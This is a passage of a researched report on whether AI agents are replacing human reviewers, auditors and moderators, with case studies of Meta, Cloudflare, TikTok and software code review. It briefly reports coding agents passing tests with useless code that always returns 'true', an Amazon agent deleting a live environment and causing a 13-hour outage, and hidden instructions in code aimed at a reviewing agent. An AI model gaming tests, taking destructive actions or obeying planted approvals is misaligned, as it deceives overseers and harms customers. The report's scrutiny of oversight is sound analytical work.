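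The test is weaker still because gains from a new technology often take years to appear, as Oxford Economics itself accepts. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than their firms' revenue and employment figures implied, and suggest that the extra revenue may arrive later. Average national productivity also depends on where displaced workers go. If an agent replaces a financial analyst who then finds work in a café, her old employer becomes more productive, but the national average rises by less than if she had left the workforce.

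Faster productivity growth would not prove that AI is replacing workers either. Ma points to evidence that remote work and downsizing in the technology sector, among other factors, better explain the productivity gains since 2021. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (July 2026) noted that companies increasingly mentioned AI when discussing productivity with investors, although AI's effect was still unclear in national data.

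Oxford Economics also argued that AI accounted for only 4.5% of the job cuts announced in the first 11 months of 2025. That was a good point then, but the share is now 21%. The productivity argument has held up better, though it applies mainly to the period before most of the AI-attributed cuts.

### Choosing a starting estimate

Challenger's 21% is the share of announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI, not the chance that AI caused any given cut. Very different situations could produce the same percentage. Suppose agents caused 5 of every 100 announced cuts and employers said so each time, but employers also wrongly credited AI with 16 others. Challenger would record 21%, and fewer than a quarter of the claims would be true. If agents caused 18, employers still said so each time, and they wrongly credited AI with only three others, Challenger would also record 21%, but six in seven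 claims would be true.

The surveys provide a better starting point. More than nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment, so before considering a company's explanation, it is reasonable to think AI is unlikely to have already reduced its workforce. The estimated likelihood should be higher for large companies than for small ones, and higher in late 2026 than when the executives answered. It should also depend on the type of work. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, companies described AI as replacing office and administrative work, which includes customer service, twice as often as enhancing it. For computing jobs, they described replacement only about 60% as often as enhancement.

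Few companies announce AI-related cuts, so an announcement should raise the estimate again. How much it should rise depends on how freely companies make such claims.

### What the figures leave out about checkers

None of these sources records whether a lost job was a checking job. Challenger sorts cuts by industry, state and stated reason. The executive surveys cover total employment or broad types of work. Studies of exposed occupations come closer, but standard occupational categories often combine people who do work with people who check it. Baslandze and colleagues use categories that group software testers with developers, and auditors with accountants. If a company dismissed all its testers and hired the same number of developers, the total for that category would not change.

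Better job titles would solve only part of the problem, because a title such as "operations specialist" doesn't show whether its holder approves payments before they go out.

*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job losses in California. These claims are better evidence than announced plans because they come from people who have lost work. However, they don't cover vacancies that a company never fills. Asking claimants whether their main duty was to approve, inspect, test or audit work would give the first broad count of lost checking jobs.

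Employers would have to supply the information that layoff counts and labour statistics leave out. A survey of executives could ask how many people, including contractors, hold review roles now and how many did a year ago. It could also ask what share of AI agents' work a person checks before it takes effect, and how that share has changed over the year. If the same companies answered for several years, researchers could see whether human checking falls after reviewers leave or whether other employees take it over.

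## Finding out whether the people removed were checkers

Readers cannot identify checkers from national statistics, so they have to look one company at a time. The fifth step is to find out what the dismissed people did and, if they checked work, what has happened to that checking.

At the online shop, a "refund specialist" might approve every refund above $200, while a "quality manager" might only draw a weekly chart of complaints. If the specialist leaves, wrong refunds may start going out the same day. If the manager leaves, the shop loses a chart. Four questions tell them apart:

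- Whose work did this person check: a colleague's, a customer's or an AI agent's?
- Could she stop the work, or only report on it afterwards?
- Did she see every item, a sample, or only what the software flagged?
- Who can stop the work now?

The last question matters most for judging whether agents work alone. If a colleague or a contractor has taken over the power to stop the work, there is still a human check on the agents.

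### Where to look

Layoff notices are public but often lack detail. LayoffTracker's *Cloudflare Inc layoffs in 2026* (2026) lists one US notice for Cloudflare, covering 224 people in San Francisco, about a fifth of the company's cut. The listing has no job titles, but US rules generally require them in the letter to the state, so the original letter is worth requesting from the state.

Old job adverts are useful because employers write them to tell applicants what the work involves. An advert from a few months before a cut usually describes the duties, who the post reports to and the kind of testing expected.

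Internal memos name the teams that lost people, though the executive who made the cut usually wrote them. Process documents are the best source, since they show who must approve what before work goes ahead. Outsiders rarely see them, but reporters obtained some from Meta.

### Meta's risk review

For years, reviewers at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, assessed new features before launch for risks such as violating users' privacy, harming children or spreading false content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), which drew on internal documents, reported that people did almost all of this work. These reviewers were checkers, because a product change could not go out to users until they had approved it.

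Meta introduced a new process for assessing product risks in the spring of 2025. The team building a product fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself confirms that it has met those requirements before launching. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether a project gets it. According to the documents, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

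Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that Meta was considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both can be true if Meta rates most decisions in those areas as low-risk, so the meaning of its statement depends largely on how it rates them.

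A questionnaire also limits the information the AI has. Suppose a team builds a map that shows users where their friends are. The team can truthfully answer that the feature collects no new data, because the app already had their locations. A human assessor might have asked who else could see the map.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them on other things, including how fast they launch. He also said that some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. But Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, thought that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, as long as people checked it.

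Krieger objects to losing a reviewer who gains nothing from a quick launch, and that objection holds even if the AI is very good. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) object to the AI itself. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the privacy group EPIC, they argue that AI replicates patterns and so cannot identify new risks. That claim is too strong, because a system that compares every proposal with hundreds of privacy laws may well find a problem that no reviewer had thought of.

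Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also argue that a model trained on Meta's past approvals would learn Meta's past tolerance for harm. Human assessors also learn what their managers will accept, but they can argue, resign or go to the press if they disagree. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji suspect that losing employees who might object suits the company.

#### The cut of October 2025

About five months after those reports, Meta cut more than 100 people from its risk organisation. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*, which draws on the New York Times, says that most of them reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, which would make them checkers.

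GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* lists the affected groups as product risk programme managers, shared services, and global security and privacy. Those names alone do not show who could hold back a launch.

Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff in a memo that the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process and needed fewer roles in some areas. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI. Ordinary software with fixed rules can automate a form. The blog adds that Meta had hired and laid off people in waves since 2020, so the company may just have tidied up its processes.

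Still, this is better evidence of substitution than most companies offer. Meta changed the process before cutting the jobs, and described the new decisions as AI-driven in its own documents. Another possible explanation is that Meta may have wanted a weaker check as well as a cheaper one. The Week mentions reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing product development.

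#### What became of the check

Meta now uses AI for most of the search for risks, and the team that built a product confirms that it meets the requirements. For most projects, no one outside that team has a veto anymore.

| Part of the review | Old process | New process, for most projects |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks and setting requirements | Assessors | AI |
| Confirming that the product meets them | Assessors | Product team |
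| Choosing whether a person reviews the project | No choice, since people reviewed nearly all | Product team |
| Power to hold back a launch | Assessors | Nobody outside the product team |

Meta says people audit the automated decisions. According to The Week, low-risk updates go to AI first and to human auditors later. An audit after launch can lead Meta to correct the system and perhaps withdraw a feature, but users have already had it by then.

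The change may matter less in the European Union. Allyn and Bond cite an internal announcement that Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and user data there. But the Irish office could still automate those decisions.

Protti described the system publicly in March 2026, in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. He wrote that the goal was a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback". He also wrote that AI "doesn't replace human judgement" and that, in most cases, it does a first pass and experts double-check for accuracy.

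If experts read every AI decision before launch, manual review would still be the default. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the experts check only a sample, or check after launch. Meta would not need many experts to check every decision. Protti puts the number of reviews at tens of thousands a year. If there are 30,000 and AI decides 27,000 of them, spending an expert hour on each would take 27,000 hours, or the working year of about 16 people. Meta could settle the question by publishing the share of AI decisions that an expert reads before launch.

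Protti's account answers part of the worry about questionnaires. He describes a system that scans product proposals and looks for gaps in code while engineers are still writing it. It depends less on what the product team chooses to disclose. It may catch problems earlier than the old assessors did, and the people who lost their veto may have been slower and less consistent. But the warnings now come from software, and if a team disagrees with one, it is unclear who can overrule the team.

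### Cloudflare's measurers

Cloudflare cut more than 1,100 people, about 20% of its staff. Prince divides employees into builders, sellers and measurers, categories he took from Peter Drucker's 1954 management book. Canadian HR Reporter lists revenue recognition, compliance and operations among the measurers, as well as the auditors, lawyers, finance staff and middle managers. Prince also described the marketing department as "teeming with measurers", so the label covers much more than checking.

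Executives differed slightly on where the cuts fell. On the day, the finance chief, Thomas Seifert, told investors that they reached "all functions and geographies" but hardly touched salespeople with quotas, according to Cloudflare's transcript. Prince posted on X that they affected back-office roles and "very few engineers", according to The Stack's *Cloudflare cuts 1100 jobs, cites 600% increase in AI use*. A breakdown by job title would show how many of the 1,100 were auditors. There may have been only a few dozen, since few companies of 5,500 people employ more.

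The groups Prince named usually do quite different work:

| Group | What it usually checks | Can it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Controls and records, mostly by sample | No, but it reports to the board |
| Revenue recognition | Whether a sale counts as revenue yet | It can keep the sale out of the accounts |
| Legal | Contracts and plans | Often, before the company signs |
| Finance | Spending, alongside preparing the accounts | Some payments |
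| Middle management | Staff and some of their output | Yes, within the team |

#### Why internal auditors count

Four months before the cut, Cloudflare advertised for an auditor, which is a review role. The listing, *Senior Internal Auditor*, describes a department that gives management and the audit committee (the board members who oversee the accounts) "independent assurance" on the main business and financial risks. The auditor would walk through processes, test them, and write up any weak controls.

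However, internal auditors mostly review work after it is done and cannot block a payment. Losing them mainly means that the board takes longer to learn that nobody is checking an agent's work.

In a passage Angelo quotes, Prince justifies the change by saying that AI can measure a company with a precision "previously impossible even for the best employees". The AI audits probably cover more than the old team did, but their precision is harder to judge. A fair test would give the AI and a team of auditors records from the same past quarter, containing known errors, and compare how many each found.

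Prince also called the AI systems "independent". For auditors, independence depends on whom they report to. Cloudflare's head of internal audit reports to the chair of the audit committee, with a secondary line to the finance chief, according to the job advert *Vice President, Internal Audit*. This lets an auditor criticise the finance department without asking its permission. That protection is lost if finance staff decide what the AI tests in finance and who reads the results, however many transactions the AI reads.

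#### Why most of the others tell us little about agents

Most of the other measurers checked people or money. For example, someone in revenue recognition might check a salesperson's claim that a customer has accepted delivery. Engineers are best placed to check the work of coding agents, and Cloudflare kept nearly all of them. So the cut is weak evidence that agents at Cloudflare now work unsupervised.

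Finance may be an exception, because Prince said the company had consolidated and automated it. If agents now prepare accounting entries, and the internal auditors who would have tested them have left, AI is both doing the work and checking it. The question is whether a person still approves the entries.

Managers may also do some of the checking. Prince argued that AI lets each manager look after more people. Suppose a manager spends five hours a week reading the work of six people, or 50 minutes each. With ten people, that falls to 30 minutes. If those people also use agents to produce twice as much, the manager has less than a third of the old time for each piece of work, even if the company cuts no checking jobs.

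#### Other reasons, and what has happened since

Prince and Zatlyn told staff that the cut was "not a cost-cutting exercise". The Decoder doubts this. Cloudflare made an operating loss of $62 million in the first quarter of 2026, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 75.9% to 71.2% in a year. Prince told investors about an operating profit of $73.1 million in the same quarter, but that figure is adjusted to leave out costs such as pay in shares.

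The Decoder also suspects that the company overhired, since headcount grew 40% in the two years to the end of 2025. This explanation is weaker, because staff numbers had not obviously outgrown the business. First-quarter revenue was a record, 34% higher than a year earlier. The losses are the better alternative explanation, and they would also explain why the company spared the people who bring in sales.

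By the end of June Cloudflare had 4,700 employees, down from 5,483 in March, with the remaining departures due by the end of September. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare shares jump 18% on revenue beat and raised full-year outlook* (2026) reports a restructuring charge of $150.7 million. Revenue growth rose to 36% in the second quarter and 39% in the third, the fastest in nearly four years according to MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026). Customers evidently did not mind losing the measurers, but they are poorly placed to notice a weak control in the accounts.

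Future hiring will be more informative. Prince expects Cloudflare to have more employees in 2027 than at any point in 2026. The advert for a head of internal audit is for someone to lead "a team of internal auditors" while the company shifts towards automated workflows, but it is undated and may be older than the cut. If Cloudflare recruits auditors again in 2027, the AI audits have probably turned out to need people. If it grows for two years without recruiting any, Prince's claim will look much stronger.

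### TikTok's moderators

Content moderators are checkers, but they check posts by a platform's users. They decide whether a post breaks the platform's rules and can take it down. At TikTok, their department is called Trust and Safety.

TikTok has cut these teams in one country after another. In October 2024 it was planning large cuts in Britain. It told reporters that it was strengthening its "global operating model" and that automated technology now removed 80% of the content that broke its rules, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). Further cuts followed in February 2025. The OECD's *TikTok Cuts Moderators to Boost AI Content Moderation* (2025), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, classes them as a hazard and lists children among the people affected.

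That summer TikTok set out to close its whole moderation team in Berlin. The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025) reports 150 dismissals and says the work would go to AI and contract workers. Zimmermann and Davies (2025), in *Berlin’s Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant*, put the number at about 160 of the 400 employees in the city. Neither number counts only moderators, because the cut also included a department that dealt with the people who make live videos, as Euronews' *TikTok content moderators in Germany strike over AI taking their jobs* (2025) reports.

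TikTok spokesperson Anna Sopel said the cuts were meant to streamline workflows and that the company remained committed to safety, according to Briefly's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI*. The cuts then reached Ireland, where TikTok has more than 2,000 staff. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) reports that the Irish communications union was concerned about fairness and transparency.

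The 80% figure is software's share of removals. It doesn't show that software could do most of the job, because nobody can count the violating posts that everyone missed. Suppose users upload 1,000 videos that break the rules. Software removes 640, moderators remove 160, and 200 stay up. The software has made 80% of the removals but caught only 64% of the bad videos. The figure also leaves out harmless videos that the software took down by mistake. The moderators' 160 may be the hard cases, such as an apparent joke that only someone who knows the local slang would recognize as a threat.

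The German union ver.di asked for severance pay of three years' salary and an extra 12 months' notice. TikTok refused to negotiate, and the staff went on strike on 23 July under the slogan "We trained your machines", according to The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025). Many of the dismissals went to the Berlin labour court. As the slogan implies, moderation software learns from decisions that people have made, and somebody has to keep making them as slang and tricks change.

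The people who do the checking after the cuts may be contractors. In Yorkshire Bylines' *Berlin TikTok staff strike over AI replacing jobs*, ver.di objects that outsourcing lets TikTok avoid responsibility for fair pay, stable conditions and psychological support. John Chadfield of Britain's Communication Workers Union complained similarly to the Bureau in 2024 that exploited moderators in poorer countries were behind the AI.

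The unions were arguing about working conditions, but their objection weakens the claim that AI replaced the Berlin team. If contractors took over most of the work, people are still checking videos and TikTok has mainly changed who employs them. If software took over most of it, TikTok now removes far more videos without a person checking them first. TikTok could settle this by publishing how many decisions people, including contractors, made on German videos before and after the cut.

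Even in the second case, the evidence would be more about automation than about agents, because most moderation software sorts posts into allowed and forbidden, which does not require planning or a series of steps.

### Where the law keeps a person in the process

Some laws prevent a company from removing every human check, though usually at a late stage and for a small share of the work.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets a platform remove a post automatically. If the user complains, Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decision, which cannot rest on automated means alone. TikTok therefore needs some human moderators for Europe, but it does not have to employ them itself or keep them in Berlin. The act also requires the largest platforms to report how many people they devote to moderation in each official EU language. The German row of TikTok's report is a good place to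 start tracing the Berlin work.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone, such as a loan refusal, if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but under the first two the person can still demand that a human step in.

A human signature at the end of the process may not satisfy that law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. It held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank that keeps one clerk to sign off on decisions based on the score could be in the same legal position as a bank with no clerk.

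The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be designed so that people can oversee and stop them. It generally does not require a person to approve each result.

In 2019, Meta paid $5 billion to settle with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, over breaches of an earlier privacy agreement. CPO Magazine traces the current form of Meta's risk organisation to that settlement, and Radical Compliance notes that the settlement requires independent audits every other year until 2039. Meta can automate much of its own review, but it cannot dismiss the outside auditors. However, it conducts tens of thousands of reviews between their audits.

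Similarly, Prince can shrink Cloudflare's audit team a great deal, but he cannot leave the accounts to AI alone. The New York Stock Exchange, where Cloudflare's shares trade, requires each listed company to have an internal audit function, although a company may hire an outside firm to provide it. US law also requires management to assess the company's financial controls every year, and at a company of Cloudflare's size an outside auditor must give an opinion on them.

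These minimums can be very low. Suppose a platform makes 100,000 automated removals a day and users complain about 2% of them. The law then requires staff to supervise 2,000 decisions, which they can do without reading each one. The platform could dismiss most of its moderators and truthfully say that it still meets every legal requirement for human review. It is more useful to ask how many automated decisions the remaining staff looked at last month and how many they reversed.

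## Reviewers and testers in software engineering

Checking was the main job of Meta's risk assessors and TikTok's moderators, so a list of the jobs cut could show that checkers had left. Such a list usually can't show this in software engineering, because most engineers write code and spend a few hours a week reviewing their colleagues' code. Even without a layoff, engineers can end up reviewing less because they run out of time. A layoff of engineers also removes reviewers, though the announcement may not mention them.

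A code reviewer reads a proposed change before it is merged into the main code. The reviewer looks for mistakes, questions the design and can withhold approval. A tester runs the software and tries to make it fail, for example by ordering a negative quantity of a product. Some companies employ full-time testers, often titled "quality assurance" (QA), and those jobs are review roles.

### How reviews pile up

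Suppose ten engineers each merge five changes a week and review five. AI agents then triple the team's changes from 50 a week to 150, and the company cuts the team to six. Each engineer now faces 25 reviews a week in place of 5. In general,

new load = old load × g / (1 − c)

where g is the growth in the team's changes and c is the share of the team that the company cuts. Here that is 5 × 3 / 0.6 = 25. The agents alone would have raised the load to 15. The calculation assumes that six people keep up the full 150 changes. If the total fell to 90 as the team shrank, each engineer would still have 15 reviews.

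At half an hour each, five reviews take 2.5 hours, or about 6% of a 40-hour week. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review. Twenty-five reviews take 12.5 hours, nearly a third of the week. The team can respond in several ways, each of which leaves evidence in the company's records.

| Response | What the six engineers do | Trace |
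|---|---|---|
| Longer hours | Add ten hours of review each to the week | Approvals in the evening and at weekends |
| Shallower reading | Give each change six minutes | Quick approvals without comments |
| Automated review | Let an AI reviewer approve most changes | Software accounts listed as reviewers |
| Sampling | Read 30 of the 150 changes and let the rest through | Merged changes with no human reviewer |

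If the engineers do none of these, the changes wait, and the records show a growing queue.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports all four traces at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many changes but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled. Activity outside working hours rose from 7% to 11%. AI reviewed about 84% of changes, up from 19%. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, though the company may not have chosen which ones to leave unread.

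The share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The total number of changes grew so much, however, that people still commented on about two thirds more changes than before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have been able to read only a fixed amount carefully, and the extra changes were approved without comment or got no human review at all.

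A silent approval can mean that the change was fine, but the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61, which should have given reviewers more to comment on. Engineers reversed merged changes no more often than before, so any harm was too small or too slow to appear in that rough measure. A count of reviewers would have suggested that checking had increased.

### The shortage of reviewers in 2026

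Orosz reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for engineers, that directors at software companies began saying in January 2026 that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it. He has also heard that some developers now approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments, while those who still read carefully feel overloaded. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review and so had an interest in that answer.

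Meta's own figures show similar pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code per change roughly doubled in a year and changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases imply that each developer produced about three times as much code for colleagues to read. The share of changes reviewed within a day was falling.

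All this suggests more demand for checking. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. It found no sign that AI reviewers were meeting this demand, as people who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up. However, the most overloaded teams may be the quickest to adopt AI review, which would hide some of its benefit.

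Hiring more reviewers may not be enough either if the code itself is worse. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the latest version of a paper by Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton covers the work records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), a machine-written summary of an earlier version, reports that firms wrote about 30% more code after adopting coding agents but did not finish measurably more work. Reviewers asked for nearly twice as many corrections per change, although the changes were no larger. The agents' code may have been worse, or firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages.

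Cuts to full-time testers are harder to document than the rise in review load. Companies were handing testing to developers long before coding agents existed. Microsoft, for instance, cut many of its dedicated testers in 2014. A company that drops its testers now may be finishing an old reorganisation. If a company says agents replaced its testers, it should be able to show who used to write and run the tests before each release, and who or what does so now. Some firms may find they need testers again. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, suggests reviving some old-school QA ideas to counter falling quality.

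### Code that no person reviews

Meta now merges some changes without waiting for a human reviewer. Its system, RADAR, first checks that a change comes from an approved source and does not affect excluded areas, such as code used in financial reporting. For most kinds of change, a statistical model must then rate the risk as low and an AI reviewer must find nothing dangerous. Changes that fail go to a person. Adams and colleagues report that Meta had merged 331,720 changes this way. People wrote some of these changes and simple rule-based programs produced others, so the share from AI agents is unclear.

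Changes that RADAR handled were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects the safest changes, which would have caused less trouble under human review too. The figures are therefore good evidence that Meta can identify low-risk changes, but much weaker evidence that RADAR reviews as well as a person does.

An AI team at StrongDM, whose software controls who can log in to a company's systems, went further. Three people, including the technology chief, formed the team in July 2025. Its rules, which the technology chief set out in February 2026, forbid people to write or review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*).

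The team found that ordinary tests could not replace the reviewer, because agents learned to pass them with useless code, such as a function that always returned "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios that describe how a customer would use the product from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code so that agents could not tailor their work to them. It also built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Okta, where agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour. The team uses a language model to judge the results and measures "satisfaction", the fraction of all runs that would probably satisfy the user.

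StrongDM says people still decide what the software should do and which scenarios it must handle. The team has replaced a second reader with testing. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026), Willison, who saw a demonstration, compares the hidden scenarios to an outside QA team.

Like any test, a scenario finds only the faults it triggers. The score also counts all failures equally. A score of 99.9% on 10,000 runs means ten failed, whether they involved a misplaced button or a dismissed employee who could still log in. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* also raises the problem that an AI checking another AI's work may miss the same faults. Having people choose the scenarios reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

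StrongDM is a real case of unsupervised operation but a poor example of job cuts. The team had three members and started with no hand-written code, so it had no reviewers to replace. McCarthy gives no defect figures. He also suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Anyone citing the team as a current example should check whether the new owner has kept the practice.

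### Monperrus's case against human review

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist in Stockholm, thinks most companies should stop requiring human review of routine changes. He makes three claims in *The End of Code Review* (2026).

Monperrus argues first that agents can serve every purpose of review, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge, faster and at lower cost. Agents resolve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from open-source projects. Earlier studies rated AI review comments as comparable to those of trained people, and agents have improved since, so those studies may understate his case. An agent can also read the whole file and run the tests, while a human reviewer often reads only the changed lines. However, SWE-bench doesn't test whether an agent can notice a problem, as a reviewer must, because each task starts with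 a report of one. In a longer version of the paper, Monperrus accepts that claims about whether agents or people are better rest on "proxy evidence" until someone compares them on a controlled benchmark. His claim is weakest on spreading knowledge, because even an excellent explanation from an agent doesn't spread knowledge if nobody reads it.

His second claim is that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. He argues that reviewers can't keep up and that they approve code because it looks right. The silent approvals that He and colleagues counted support the claim that reviewers can't keep up. His evidence that they approve code because it looks right is a 2015 article about Microsoft, written long before agents produced code. Chen and Stratton found that reviewers asked for twice as many corrections, which counts against the idea that they approve everything. A company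 can also relieve overloaded reviewers by hiring more of them or by insisting on smaller changes. His argument is much stronger against giving one engineer 25 reviews a week than against giving her five.

Monperrus claims that human review of routine changes is no longer worth the time and delay. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their hours on review, and changes often wait more than a day for it. He reasons that people will find fewer errors as agents find more, but he doesn't estimate how many errors a person would still catch after an agent's review, or how much damage those errors would do. Meta's results support his claim for the safest changes, a narrower group than the bug fixes and new features he has in mind.

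Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, and have agents refer uncertain cases to people. But an agent that has missed an error may not classify the case as uncertain. He acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions in code that tell the reviewing agent to approve it, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

### Review as the scarce skill

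Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls review "the most leveraged skill in software right now". He argues that agents have made writing code fast but people read no faster than before, so the hard part is becoming confident that a change is right. He agrees with Monperrus that people can no longer read every line. Unlike Monperrus, he wants engineers to sample and audit the agents' work, which can uncover errors that no agent flagged. He also wants a person to decide whether a change is worth making.

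Osmani cites an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 changes. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4% of those places were flagged by only one tool. Osmani takes this as a reason to run several different tools, which Monperrus also recommends. Relying on one tool is risky because each missed most of what the others flagged, although some of the flags may have been false alarms.

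Problems at companies that use agents heavily give Osmani's view some support. Orosz quotes Financial Times reports that Amazon's retail business had a run of outages, some of them involving AI-assisted changes. In March 2026, a few months after it began cutting thousands of managers, Amazon told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

In an earlier failure at Amazon's cloud business, engineers let an agent make changes to a live system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer service for 13 hours. Code review would not necessarily have prevented this; the useful check would have been a person's approval before the agent acted. At Anthropic, where AI writes about 80% of the code, the Claude website kept erasing the first words that customers typed. The company fixed the fault three days after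 Orosz complained publicly, but a tester would probably have found it within minutes.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) offers broader evidence, from 22,000 developers. As teams went from their lowest to their highest use of AI, incidents per change more than tripled, and the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Faros sells software to engineering managers, and other changes at these companies over the two years studied may have contributed to these increases. The report also omits the starting level of unreviewed changes, so readers can't tell whether they are common or rare. Agents opened fewer than 1% of all changes on their own initiative, so a person opened nearly every unreviewed change or asked an agent to open it. The agent's work was unsupervised only if that person hadn't read it either.

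## Checking quality after reviewers have gone

When a company removes its reviewers and reports no drop in quality, the agents may be doing good work, or nobody may be left to notice the bad work. The sixth step is to find out which by following results for at least a year.

A year of data lets a reader compare each month with the same month before the cut, so a rush of returns after Christmas isn't mistaken for a failure of the agents. It also allows time to find errors that are slow to appear. A customer notices a missing refund within days, but a sale entered in the wrong quarter may go unnoticed until the annual audit.

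| What to track | Who can see it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that customers, auditors or regulators find | The company, and the public for vehicle recalls and corrected accounts | Outsiders miss many errors |
| Complaints | The company, and any regulator or ombudsman that takes them | They fall if complaining gets harder |
| Rework, such as reopened cases and reversed code | Staff and managers | Nobody redoes work whose faults nobody has noticed |
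| Incidents, such as outages and data leaks | The company and the customers affected | They are rare, so a quiet year may be luck |
| Spending on contractors | The finance department and the contractors | It also rises when the business grows |
| Reposted jobs | Anyone | A new title can hide the old duties |

All of these except the job adverts work better as rates, such as complaints per thousand orders, because agents often increase the amount of work done.

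### How recorded errors can fall while harm rises

A company's own error count is the easiest measure to get wrong, because reviewers find most of the errors it includes. Suppose the online shop's agent approves 10,000 refunds, and 3% of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 70% of those errors before the money goes out. The rest reach customers, who report a third of them. The shop then dismisses the reviewers, and the agent carries on as before.

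| | With reviewers | Without reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 300 | 300 |
| Caught by reviewers | 210 | 0 |
| Reach customers | 90 | 300 |
| Reported by customers | 30 | 100 |
| Errors in the shop's records | 240 | 100 |

A manager could honestly present the 58% fall in recorded errors as proof that the agent works well alone, even though more than three times as many customers get the wrong amount.

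If the agent makes E errors, reviewers catch a share c of them, and customers report a share r of those that get through, dismissing the reviewers lowers the recorded count by

E × c × (1 − r)

In this case, the figure is 300 × 0.7 × 2/3 = 140. The better the reviewers were, the more the records seem to improve when the reviewers leave.

Counting customers' reports separately helps, since they rise from 30 to 100, in line with the harm. But this works only while customers keep reporting the same share of errors. If the shop also makes its complaints form hard to find and customers report only one error in ten, the count will be 30, the same as before the cut.

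An independent sampling audit doesn't depend on customers. Someone outside the refunds team picks 1,000 of the 10,000 finished refunds at random and compares each with the order. She should find about 9 errors before the cut and about 30 after it. The comparison holds even if she misses some, as long as she misses the same share each time. The audit takes roughly a tenth of the reviewers' old working time, but it has to begin before they leave, or the shop will have no earlier figure to compare. It must also include refunds that no software flagged. Meta says people audit its automated risk decisions, and the error rate in a random sample of those decisions would be far more useful than knowing that audits happen.

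An audit can also provide evidence that an agent no longer needs reviewers. To replace them without any increase in harm, the shop's agent would have to lower its own error rate from 3% to 0.9%. If the auditor still found only about 9 errors in 1,000 after the reviewers left, that would be good evidence that the agent had improved enough.

Counts of reversed code changes can mislead in the same way as the shop's records. Engineers reverse a change only when somebody notices a fault in it, so the steady reversal rate that He and colleagues found is weak evidence that quality did not fall.

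### A trial that counted the missed errors

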